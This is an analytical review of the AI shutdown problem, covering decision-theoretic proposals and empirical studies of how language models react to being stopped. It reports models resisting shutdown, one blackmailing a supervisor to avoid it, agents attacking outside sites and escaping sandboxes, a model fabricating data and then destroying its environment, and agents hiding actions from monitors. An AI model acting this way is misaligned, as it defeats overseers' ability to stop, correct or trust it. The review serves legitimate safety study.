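Thornley anticipates part of this criticism in his 2025 paper. He discusses a similar case in which someone refuses to pay a shady character to protect their car. The refusal is a mistake because they would rather pay and have an intact car than not pay and have a smashed one. A POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so by its own standards it isn't making a mistake. Thornley also argues that competent agents are always uncertain about how long their run will be, which means that in practice they wouldn't choose lengths at random the way agents in the gridworlds do.

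This answers the charge that the agent is confused, but its owner may still lose a great deal. In Thornley's own example, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and stealing makes an early shutdown 99% likely. Whichever it chooses, the agent earns another $100 if it isn't shut down early. The owner can expect about $100 from honest work and $3 from theft, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in $1 more whether or not it is shut down early.

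Thornley accepts this as a downside and replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. This is a reasonable answer for small thefts, but if the reckless act is a serious attack, shutting the agent down afterward does not undo the damage.

### Agents that respond to a request

Thorstad also questions whether the theorems show that a remedy with such drawbacks is necessary. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but drops it when told to. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating it, and a preference for dropping it conditional on being asked. On Thorstad's reading, Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent does about the button before anyone has asked it to shut down.

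A request can change an agent's decision by giving it information. Suppose continuing is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe, and shutdown is worth 0. If the agent thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, continuing is worth about 9. If an urgent request to shut down raises its estimate to 5%, continuing is worth about −40, so the agent wants to stop. An agent that respects people's wishes may also see ignoring a request as bad in itself, which would break the theorem's condition that the agent has no objection to tampering.

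Both effects depend on the agent's goals. A machine that cares only about paperclips will take the request as a warning that somebody is about to stop it. Thorstad responds that an AI can fail to do everything people want without being so unconcerned with them that it ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He is right that the theorems don't establish such unconcern. But Thornley wants a backup in case an AI is that unconcerned, and showing that this may be unlikely doesn't make the backup unnecessary.

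Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised the value of listening to people in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a robot wants whatever its human wants but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human allows the good plan and stops the bad one. The robot therefore leaves its off switch working.

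This changes if the human makes mistakes. If the human is wrong 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4, which is still better than acting at once. If the human is wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot does better to ignore them. The more confident the robot is, the less error it will tolerate. If it is 95% sure the plan is good, it waits only if the human is wrong less than 5% of the time. A capable machine that has learned a lot about people may therefore be less willing to defer to them, and if its confidence is misplaced, it will override them when they are right.

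In *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons why the robot might not defer. First, it might not value learning what the human thinks. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information, but agents that follow some other decision rules can prefer to go without it. Second, even a robot that values learning may not be certain that the human's decision will reveal what the human really prefers.

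*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with Thornley's. It treats the shutdown problem as a game in which the human sends the machine a shutdown instruction along with information about what they want. As in the off-switch game, the machine's objective is to satisfy human preferences. If training gives the machine a different objective, its uncertainty about what people want is no longer a reason to let them switch it off.

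## Restarts, copies and selection after an AI stops

An AI's owners can usually start it again, whether it sought its own shutdown or merely permitted it. If it stopped before finishing its job, they have a commercial reason to train away its tendency to stop.

### How many versions it takes

Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of an AI, one after another, and each stops itself with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 stop is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one keeps running is about 88%. If each version stops with probability 0.99 but developers build 100 of them, the chance that at least one keeps running is still about 63%. To bring that chance below 5%, each of the 100 versions would have to stop with a probability of about 0.9995.

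The result is the same whether one company builds all 20 versions or five companies build four each. A company that gives up after its first shutdown removes only its own later versions from the count. A version that keeps running may be harmless, but if it isn't, people need another way to stop it.

Real versions aren't independent, because developers reuse data, code and training methods. In the extreme case, either every version stops or none does. If each version has a 90% chance of stopping, the chance that at least one keeps running is then 10%, whether there are 20 versions or 2,000. But in that bad case no version stops, so the developers never get a warning.

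Developers may also learn from each stop how to prevent the next one. Suppose the first version stops with probability 0.9, the second with 0.8, the third with 0.7 and so on. After five versions, the chance that at least one has kept running is about 85%, compared with 41% if the probability of stopping had stayed at 0.9.

People could instead learn that they should give up. If they have a 50% chance of abandoning the project after each stop, and each version stops with probability 0.9, the chance that any version ever keeps running is 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. If they never give up, some version will eventually keep running. This takes 10 versions on average when each stops with probability 0.9, and 100 when each stops with probability 0.99. A more reliable stop therefore gives people more time, and the eventual outcome depends on how they respond.

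Conitzer doubts that even careful repairs after each shutdown would be enough, because a dangerous capability that developers hadn't anticipated would probably emerge eventually. He notes that the same concern applies to any safety method that relies on switching an AI off when people detect something alarming.

### Selection without a plan

Online critics of Goldstein and Robinson's proposal for shutdown-seeking AI argued that such systems would be selected against even if nobody tried to remove the shutdown goal, because people stop using systems that stop and keep and copy those that continue.

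Suppose 99% of the systems in use tend to stop themselves and the other 1%, the persistent systems, don't. In each round, half of the first group stop, and users replace them with copies of whatever is still running. The ratio of persistent systems to the others doubles every round, so persistent systems make up more than half the total after seven rounds and about 91% after ten. If only a tenth of the first group stop in each round, persistent systems become the majority after 44 rounds.

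Developers would speed this up by retraining systems that stopped too often, and users would do so by looking for prompts that kept them working. The goal could also disappear when AIs help build other AIs. If each generation passes it on with probability 0.95, the chance that it survives 20 generations is about 36%.

This argument requires that systems differ in how readily they stop and that copies inherit the difference. Even then, selection against stopping unprompted needn't favour resistance to shutdown. Customers have no reason to drop a system that keeps working until they tell it to stop, but they have good reason to drop one that ignores that instruction. Selection would therefore remove shutdown-seeking systems but could leave neutral or obedient ones. A system that resisted shutdown would gain an advantage only if people failed to notice the resistance or couldn't remove the system.

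### When a stop serves as a warning

A shutdown could instead alarm developers enough that they pause. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is some evidence of how a developer responds to a warning, although people made every decision to stop, and no model chose to end its own training.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while smaller runs tested the safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to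 Astra* (2026), but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

Less than a month later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's restricted environments and found previously unknown software flaws, which engineers fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

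The repairs may not have been complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a review by METR and Redwood Research that found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

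By late November, OpenAI had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people can control them reliably. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate at both companies about whether to train new models at all. Some insiders would keep the most advanced models inside the company, but those models would still be running. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

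These warnings led to pauses, and OpenAI used the time to investigate and make repairs. But it then trained and released further models, whereas Conitzer's safety theorem requires developers to stop building stronger systems. The warnings were also unusually hard to ignore, since they involved agents acting against other organisations or getting past security barriers. A model that quietly switched itself off would harm nobody, and its developers could more easily dismiss the event as a bug. They might take it more seriously if they had agreed beforehand what a shutdown would mean.

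Competition makes such agreements hard to keep. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company rolled back the commitment in February 2026, and that its rationale concerned what happens when one developer pauses alone.

The law rarely settles when a restart is acceptable. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies what people must preserve after a stop or when operation may resume.

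### What an agent gains by staying off

A possible restart also affects what an agent has reason to do before it stops. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 receives a single reward when it shuts down. A later restart can't take that reward away, so the agent can stop without trying to prevent one.

Now suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it is off. Designers might choose this scheme to keep the agent from waiting beside its shutdown button to collect rewards for being close. If nobody ever revives the agent, being off is worth 100. If there is a 1% chance at each step that somebody revives it and prevents it from stopping again, being off is worth only about 50. The agent would therefore spend up to 68 steps making revival impossible before shutting down.

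If people revived the agent but left the switch within reach, it could turn itself off again after one step. Being off would then be worth about 99.02, compared with 99 if the agent first spent even one step on preventing revival, so it would do better to stop immediately. The agent has a reason to prevent revival almost entirely because it expects developers to strengthen the barrier or train the goal away. Developers could weaken that reason by promising to do neither, but only if the agent believed them, and they have a commercial reason to break the promise.

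An agent can prevent its revival by deleting itself only if there are no backups and nobody knows how to train the same system again. Otherwise, it gains from acting against the people who could revive it, or from leaving another system behind to do so. That second system would have to keep running and obstructing people for as long as anyone might attempt a revival, so it would have the usual reason to prevent them from switching it off.

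An AI that wants to run again after a shutdown might use the work it leaves behind to get people to restart it. Conitzer considers keeping an AI sealed off while it runs and examining its answers only after shutting it down. He warns that the answers might be designed to trick people into restarting it outside the sealed environment. The AI could have a reason to do this if it suspected that people were looking at its answers before they switched it off.

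### Which copies count as the agent

A machine that aims to be off needs some rule for what counts as itself. Such a rule is hard to define for language models, which usually run as many separate instances of the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves).

If an agent aims to be shut down and counts only its current run as itself, it achieves its goal as soon as that run ends. It has no reason to prevent a restart, because it considers a new run of the same weights a different agent. This goal is easy to satisfy but gives people little protection, because thousands of other instances may still be running.

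If the agent counts every copy of its weights as itself, its shutdown would protect people much better. But it would have to reach every server and backup that holds a copy, and a model that customers use over the internet has no ordinary way to do this. It would also have to decide which altered copies to include. Engineers compress models, train them further and average them with other models, and it isn't clear which of the results would still be the same agent.

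Defenders of shutdown-seeking AI reply that an agent with human-level abilities would have some representation of itself, and that designers could use it to define shutdown. For an agent that keeps a running record of its experiences, shutdown could mean adding nothing more to that record. This gives a clear test for one agent, but the same trade-off remains, because the more copies the definition covers, the more the agent has to do in the world before it is off.

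People face a similar difficulty when they try to stop a system from outside. Perez points out that stopping an activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere. In July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

An agent may also have reason to care about copies that it doesn't regard as itself. In Conitzer's example, many similar AIs all want to be off. Suppose one has a 60% chance of reaching shutdown alone and a 90% chance if the others help. Helping them first would delay its own shutdown by five steps, which reduces the value of that shutdown by about 5% at a discount factor of 0.99.

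Under causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects, the AI should proceed with its own shutdown, since helping the others wouldn't cause them to help in return. Evidential decision theory also treats the AI's choice as evidence of what the others will do. If they certainly won't help when it doesn't, helping is better as long as the probability that they would help in return is above about 10%. Conitzer notes that helping may also be better under functional decision theory.

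Even a weak link between the AIs' decisions could therefore lead one of them to act on the world before it stopped. If they also wanted to stay off, they might prevent one another from being restarted, but at least one would have to keep running to do so. By the same reasoning, AIs that want to keep running could protect one another from shutdown.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

Developers may store a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic committed in 2025 to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights makes retirement reversible, which has opposite effects on an agent that wants to keep running and one that wants to stop.

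An agent that wants to continue loses less by accepting shutdown if it might run again. Suppose it expects a 30% chance that people will revive it after 500 steps and let it carry on as before. With a discount factor of 0.9999, this preserves about 29% of the value of continuing. With a factor of 0.99, it preserves only 0.2%, so the chance of revival gives an impatient agent almost no reason to accept shutdown. It also gives little reason to an agent whose goal lies outside itself. An AI built to make coffee makes none while its weights are archived, and its owners may never give it that job again.

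If an agent wants to stay off, a commitment to preserve its weights guarantees that somebody will be able to revive it. Deleting the weights would remove this threat but would also destroy evidence about why the agent stopped. A shutdown-neutral agent wouldn't spend effort on staying off or being revived, so developers could preserve its weights without giving it a reason to interfere.

### When people depend on the system

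Stopping can itself cause harm. Perez explains that an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the release that operators want to prevent, so they shut the plant down in ordered steps. On a railway, halting one train affects the rest of the network. An AI that controls equipment and exchanges work with other systems could pose both problems.

Conitzer wants an AI to shut down gracefully and quickly, but these aims conflict once people rely on the AI. It may need time to finish dangerous operations and return control to people. The longer this takes, the more opportunity it has to do other things, including trying to prevent its own revival.

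An AI service can disappear suddenly. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company withdrew both from everyone because it couldn't sort users by nationality. Access returned in stages and was fully restored on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block a known way around the safeguards. People caused this stop too, and the public version had been available for only three days, so few users can have come to depend on it. A system that had managed a hospital's supplies for years would be much harder to replace.

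The obvious backup is an older, less capable version. Conitzer thinks this may work if the damage from the shutdown isn't too immediate. But the AI may have become able to shut itself down because something changed in the world, such as the publication of a discovery. Older versions could then use the same discovery to shut themselves down. The more similar the versions are, the more likely the backup is to stop too.

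Dependence also increases the pressure to restart quickly. If every day without the system puts patients at risk, its operators may turn it back on before they know why it stopped. Perez recommends fallbacks that don't rely on AI. These would let a hospital keep working while investigators examined the system.

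## What today's language models do about stopping

Researchers can test how a language model reacts to shutdown by giving it a job, telling it to stop partway through and recording what it does next. Users and developers have also reported unplanned cases, in which a model abandoned its work or attacked the software it was running on. The tests and reports concern six different behaviours:

| Behaviour | What observers record | What else could produce it |
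|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a shutdown | The model acts to prevent or delay it | Unclear or conflicting instructions |
| Arguing against a shutdown | The model objects, refuses or bargains | Doubt that the request is genuine |
| Accepting a shutdown | The model stops when told | Readiness to obey anyone, even an impostor |
| Quitting a task | The model abandons work it could continue | Confusion about what has happened |
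| Leaving a conversation | The model uses an option to end the chat | Training to refuse harmful requests |
| Damaging its own environment | The model deletes or disables software it depends on | An attempt to rescue a broken task |

None of the six is enough to show that a model has a lasting wish to continue existing or to stop. A model with such a wish would act on it in many situations and under many wordings, and would sometimes give up something else for it. The wish would also have to concern the model's own existence rather than its task. Most tests put a model in a single situation, and the model usually starts the next test with no memory of the last.

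It is especially hard to tell whether a model has the goal of staying on or of finishing its task, because a shutdown in the middle of the task prevents both. Researchers could separate the two goals by shutting the model down after it finishes the task, or by cancelling the task and leaving the model on.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The best-known experiment comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a notice warned the model that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

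According to Thorstad's account of the results, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. The rate depends on the set-up. Palisade Research reported in an earlier post that o3 resisted in 79 of 100 initial runs.

Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. Its resistance fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown had priority over everything else. Even at that rate, an operator who had to stop 1,000 agents would expect about 20 to carry on.

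Thorstad doesn't find the high initial rates surprising. The models had instructions to complete a task, and nothing indicated that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. A model that has learned to get past obstacles, such as a missing file or a failing program, may treat a shutdown script as another obstacle.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this explanation on three leading models in 2025. Resistance disappeared when they strengthened the instruction by telling the models how to allow the shutdown, which was to keep asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when they explained that the models were being shut down to be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system.

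The models seem to have taken the news of their permanent deletion as a sign that somebody really intended the shutdown. If they had been trying to survive, the news should have made them resist more. The result doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on that a clear instruction can override, and some models might also have behaved well because they recognised the test.

Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models. He concludes that it gives little support to the claim that AI would resist shutdown when continuing meant catastrophe. That is fair, but the other two models also resisted in most runs until told not to. An operator who forgets to give that instruction, or doesn't expect to need a shutdown, gets the behaviour the models show without it.

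### Stop requests that a model can check

A maths test with a shutdown script is easy to recognise as a test, and it leaves unclear whether the shutdown notice comes from the model's operator or an intruder. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) is designed to reduce both problems. It uses recordings of agents at work, which may come from a different model than the one being tested. Each recording is cut off at some point, a request to stop is inserted, and the model under test is asked to respond.

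When asked to stop, the model can comply, postpone or refuse. It can also ask for a check on whether the request carries the trusted operator's digital signature, but it doesn't have to. Biyani and colleagues count a model as non-compliant if it postpones, refuses or keeps working after a genuine request.

The study tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs to carry out by typing commands) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding assistants). Each recording was interrupted at ten points, and each model was given six wordings of the request at each point, for a total of 63,000 tests.

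Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Three open-weight models accounted for most of these failures. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench but 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, so a low rate on one kind of work is weak evidence of a low rate on another. On SWE-chat, four of the seven models complied every time.

These rates are far below Palisade's, but the difference isn't evidence that models have become more obedient. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and Biyani and colleagues always told the model to stop, whereas Palisade's first runs only warned it of a shutdown.

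Models sometimes failed to comply even after checking a request's signature and confirming that it was genuine. On SWE-chat, these cases made up 61% of non-compliant responses and a little under 1% of all tests. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix.

In most non-compliant responses on the two benchmarks, the model issued another command for the task instead of choosing the postpone or refuse action. A monitor that looked only for those two actions would therefore miss most non-compliance.

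### The reasons models give

Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort the explanations models gave when they did not comply. On Terminal-Bench, the most common explanations were that the request looked suspicious (39%) and that the task came first (22%). On SWE-chat, models said that the task came first in 26% of cases and that the request looked suspicious in 21%. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in more than half of cases and said that they had nearly finished in 14%.

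None of the named categories is a wish to keep existing, though a few such cases could fall in the category for all other reasons, which covers 8 to 17% of cases. Biyani and colleagues also caution that a stated reason may not be what caused the behaviour.

Some of the responses recorded as resistance were apparently mistakes. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but then selected the action for postponing. Without these responses, the SWE-chat non-compliance rate would fall from 1.4% to roughly 1.1%.

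The wording of the requests is a better clue to why models don't comply than the explanations are. Two of the six requests don't mention ending the model. One is an instruction to stop and not continue with the task, and the other is a notice that the team has cancelled the task and won't use the model's changes. If non-compliance came mainly from a drive to survive, these two should produce the least of it. But on SWE-chat, the instruction to stop produced the most, at 2.7%. The cancellation notice produced the least in all three collections, which fits a drive to finish tasks, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish.

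The timing of non-compliance on SWE-bench points the same way. The rate rose from 0.3% early in a recording to 1.2% near the end. An agent that discounts later rewards loses the most if it is interrupted just before it succeeds, even though almost none of its run is left to protect by then.

This pattern doesn't hold on Terminal-Bench, where Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% at the start to 2.9% at the end, largely because it treated the request with less suspicion.

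### Models that stop for anyone

Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests without a signature check, so the request arrived as ordinary text. In another test, they hid a request to stop inside the files and query results that a model read while working. Nobody with authority had sent this request, so the right response was to ignore it. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Non-compliant, with signature check | Non-compliant, without check | Stopped for a planted request |
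|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests to stop when it couldn't verify them, and none when a signature let it do so. A model protecting its own existence would have no reason to treat signed requests differently. Its caution also made it almost impossible to stop with a planted request.

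Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped when its operator asked, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests. It may just follow any instruction that looks urgent, so its compliance with the operator does not show that it is indifferent to its own end, or even eager for it. With only 32 planted requests, small differences between models mean little, but the difference between 26 and 0 is too large for chance to explain.

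The lack of a check mattered more than most differences in wording, though wording still had a large effect. Without a check, models failed to comply in 31% of Terminal-Bench tests when warned that they had used 95% of their budget, but in only 3% when told that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. Both messages included an instruction to stop immediately. Some models treated the budget warning as a deadline. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

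### Threats, bias and loyalty to other models

Blackmail is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at five o'clock. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that models from across the industry had behaved like this in such scenarios.

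Writing a threat goes beyond overlooking an instruction. But the experimenters had designed the scenario so that the model faced shutdown within a few hours and knew a secret it could use to try to prevent it. The experiment shows that models could notice an impending shutdown and go on to act against it. It doesn't measure how often they would do so in ordinary office work. The newer report by Lynch and colleagues covers other failures, such as sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

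Researchers have also looked for subtler signs, such as the self-preservation bias studied by Migliarini and colleagues (2026). Suppose a model recommends replacing a company's AI system with a slightly better one in 90 out of 100 cases when it isn't involved, but in only 50 when it is the system to be replaced. The merits are the same, so the difference comes from the model's role. This kind of comparison can reveal a bias the model doesn't admit to. It still wouldn't establish that the model wants to live, because people also argue for keeping their jobs, and a model that learned from their writing may reproduce those arguments.

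Potter and colleagues (2026) study models that protect other models from shutdown. Self-preservation can't be the direct motive, since the interfering model isn't the one at risk. It might have learned that destroying another model is wrong, or it might need the other model for its own task. For an operator, the motive may matter less than the result, which is that an AI with nothing to lose still can't be trusted to shut down another.

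Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help an AI escape human control. For each study, three reviewers judged whether the test measured the right thing, whether it covered enough of it and whether the results would carry over to real use. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence points towards it but has serious weaknesses. The rating describes the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability.

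No study in the review scored well on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The rating came out low even though the choice of studies probably favoured striking results, which attract more attention than null ones. But the review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and far more capable ones have appeared since. Uuk and colleagues say that a weak rating for older systems doesn't limit what newer ones may do.

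### Leaving a conversation

Evidence that models sometimes prefer to stop comes mostly from conversations. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Danielle Ensign, Henry Sleight and Kyle Fish (2025) counted how often models left a chat when given the option. They offered it as a tool the model could call, a phrase it could write, or a direct question about whether it wanted to leave.

When models continued real conversations, they left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method of exit. Ensign and colleagues think these figures are too high because many of the conversations had begun with a different model, which can raise the rate up to fourfold, and because some answers to the direct question were false positives. Their corrected range is 0.06% to 7%.

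Leaving a conversation overlaps with refusing a request but isn't the same. In up to 13% of the continued conversations, a model left without having refused anything. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, tended to make models refuse less and leave more. A model that keeps answering may therefore still leave if it has the option.

A model loses very little by leaving a chat, because its weights stay the same and go on answering thousands of other people. To conclude that models want to stop existing, researchers would have to see them leave pleasant and useful conversations as readily as abusive ones, and choose an exit that switched them off rather than one that only changed the subject.

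In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in its chat service if a user persisted with abuse or harmful requests after several attempts to redirect them. The user could start a new chat immediately. Anthropic told Claude not to use the option when a user might be at risk of harming themselves or others. In tests before release, Claude had shown what the company described as a pattern of apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. Anthropic said it was unsure whether Claude has any moral status and presented the feature as an easy precaution.

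### Quitting when nobody offers an exit

A few accounts describe models that tried to quit when they had no way to do so. In *Vending-Bench* (Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business over a long period. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. The simulation had no way to close it and kept charging a daily fee of $2. Claude mistook the fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

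That model wanted to end the job, or at least behaved as if it did, but it kept acting and put its remaining effort into trying to convince others that the business had closed. The trouble began with a factual mistake about a delivery, and the model would have had no reason to quit if it had read its messages correctly.

In the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini repeatedly called itself a disgrace after failing coding tasks. A Google product manager described this as a looping bug that the company was fixing. Language models are known to get stuck repeating themselves, because writing a sentence can make them more likely to write it again. The self-criticism may reflect Gemini's training text, in which programmers complain about themselves, more than a state that Gemini was in.

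Declarations of independence need the same caution. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes an unreleased model that added instructions to the notes it kept for itself. OpenAI found 27 such notes. In one, the model wrote that it was "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots" and should feel no obligation to be subservient. A note like this is a practical problem because it could change how the model behaves when it reads it later. But the note contains nothing about survival or shutdown, and the model could drop the persona as easily as it had taken it up.

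Nobody seems to have published data on how often models try to end their own operation when no one has offered them the option. This would be hard to measure because most agents already have a normal way to finish, such as submitting an answer, and an agent that submits a poor answer early looks the same whether it wanted to stop or wrongly thought it was done. Researchers would have to give agents a way to switch themselves off without mentioning it, then compare how often they used it on tasks that were going well and on tasks that had failed.

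### The model that tried to destroy its test environment

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case that looks at first like an attempted suicide. According to the Austrian newspaper Heute, which relays a report by heise online, a model had to grade a set of chats but didn't have the files. It made up seven complete chats and graded those. When this didn't work, it briefly considered admitting that it had failed.

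It decided instead to destroy its working environment, expecting a restart to bring the missing files. It tried to delete the programming language Python and to end the main process. It then removed the program that managed its container, the sealed-off part of the computer where it was running, and tried to kill that program's process. When none of this caused a restart, it tried to delete system directories.

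An automated OpenAI system that looks for misbehaviour flagged the run for human review. OpenAI concluded that developers should also examine runs that seem to have simply stopped partway, and said that its models' overall rate of problematic behaviour was low.

Accounts differ on what the model expected to happen to it. According to Heute's first report, the model's own record stated that it might no longer work afterwards, and it accepted the risk. Heute's *OpenAI-KI-Modell dreht durch und zerlegt sich selbst*, based on a report by the technology magazine t3n, reports that the model recognised it might break its own control terminal. This is a smaller risk, because a model that loses the terminal it uses to give commands can no longer act in that environment but still has its weights, which sit on other machines. The model didn't expect to end for good in either version, since the plan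 depended on something starting up again.

t3n's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) gives a reason why the model destroyed its environment, though the headline calls the destruction groundless. Without the files, the model had almost no chance of completing its task. Suppose it valued a completed task at 1 and every other outcome, including admitting failure, at 0. If it thought that a restart had a 20% chance of bringing the files, and that the restarted run would then have a 90% chance of success, destroying the environment was worth 0.18. Any value above 0 would have made destruction better than admitting failure.

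If the files had been in place, the same model would have had no reason to touch its environment, because it could have graded the chats and succeeded nine times in ten without a restart. For an agent that wanted to be off, the files would make no difference, and the prospect of a restart would be a reason against the plan. Such an agent could also have ended the run more easily by reporting that the files were missing.

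The case is therefore similar to those of the chess robot and the coffee machine, which protect themselves because they have to keep running to achieve their goals. This model put itself at risk because a fresh start seemed necessary to finish its task. To act this way, it only had to care that the task got done, regardless of which run did it. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ended their own runs for a similar reason, to help others get past the scorer.

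Giving more value to honest reports of failure could make restarting less attractive. If the model had valued such a report at 0.3, reporting failure would have been better than a restart, with its expected value of 0.18. Training could also encourage crashes by accident. If developers discard every crashed run and start a replacement, a crash is worth as much as an average run. A model with a 60% success rate would then gain from crashing whenever its chance of success on the current task fell below 60%. There is no evidence in the reports that OpenAI's system worked this way, but the possibility is a reason to take the company's advice about interrupted runs seriously.

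Models have done similar damage without anything that looks like a decision to end themselves. In an account of monitoring its long-running agents, OpenAI describes a model that had many stuck search processes. The model issued a command to kill every process it could, and the command timed out. It was trying to clear the stuck searches, and its own processes happened to be among those it could kill. OpenAI rated the incident as low severity.

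Blick's *ChatGPT löscht wichtige Dateien* collects complaints from users who say that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, deleted their files and, in one case, a whole database. Before the release, OpenAI had warned that the model tended to treat anything nobody had forbidden as permitted. In an internal test, OpenAI told it to delete virtual computers 1, 2 and 3. It couldn't find them, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7 instead. A model this ready to delete things will sometimes delete something it needs itself. A few complaints don't establish how often the model deletes files it shouldn't, and at least one of the users had reportedly given it full access to his computer.

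### How prompts and training data shift the behaviour

Small changes to the prompt cut resistance to shutdown in Palisade's experiment from about nine runs in ten to almost none. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where operators normally put their standing rules, than when it came from the user. Operators who put the instruction in the system prompt may therefore get less protection than the best figures suggest.

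How often models leave conversations also changes with the wording of the exit option. Behaviour this sensitive is poor evidence of a settled preference for leaving or staying. Developers can't rely on a single measurement of the rate either, because customers will write prompts that nobody tested.

Training changes a model's default behaviour, which prompts then modify. Thornley's co-workers used training to roughly halve the probability that two small models would choose to influence their own shutdown. Training can also have unintended effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Earlier work had found, for example, that training on outdated names for birds can make a model answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

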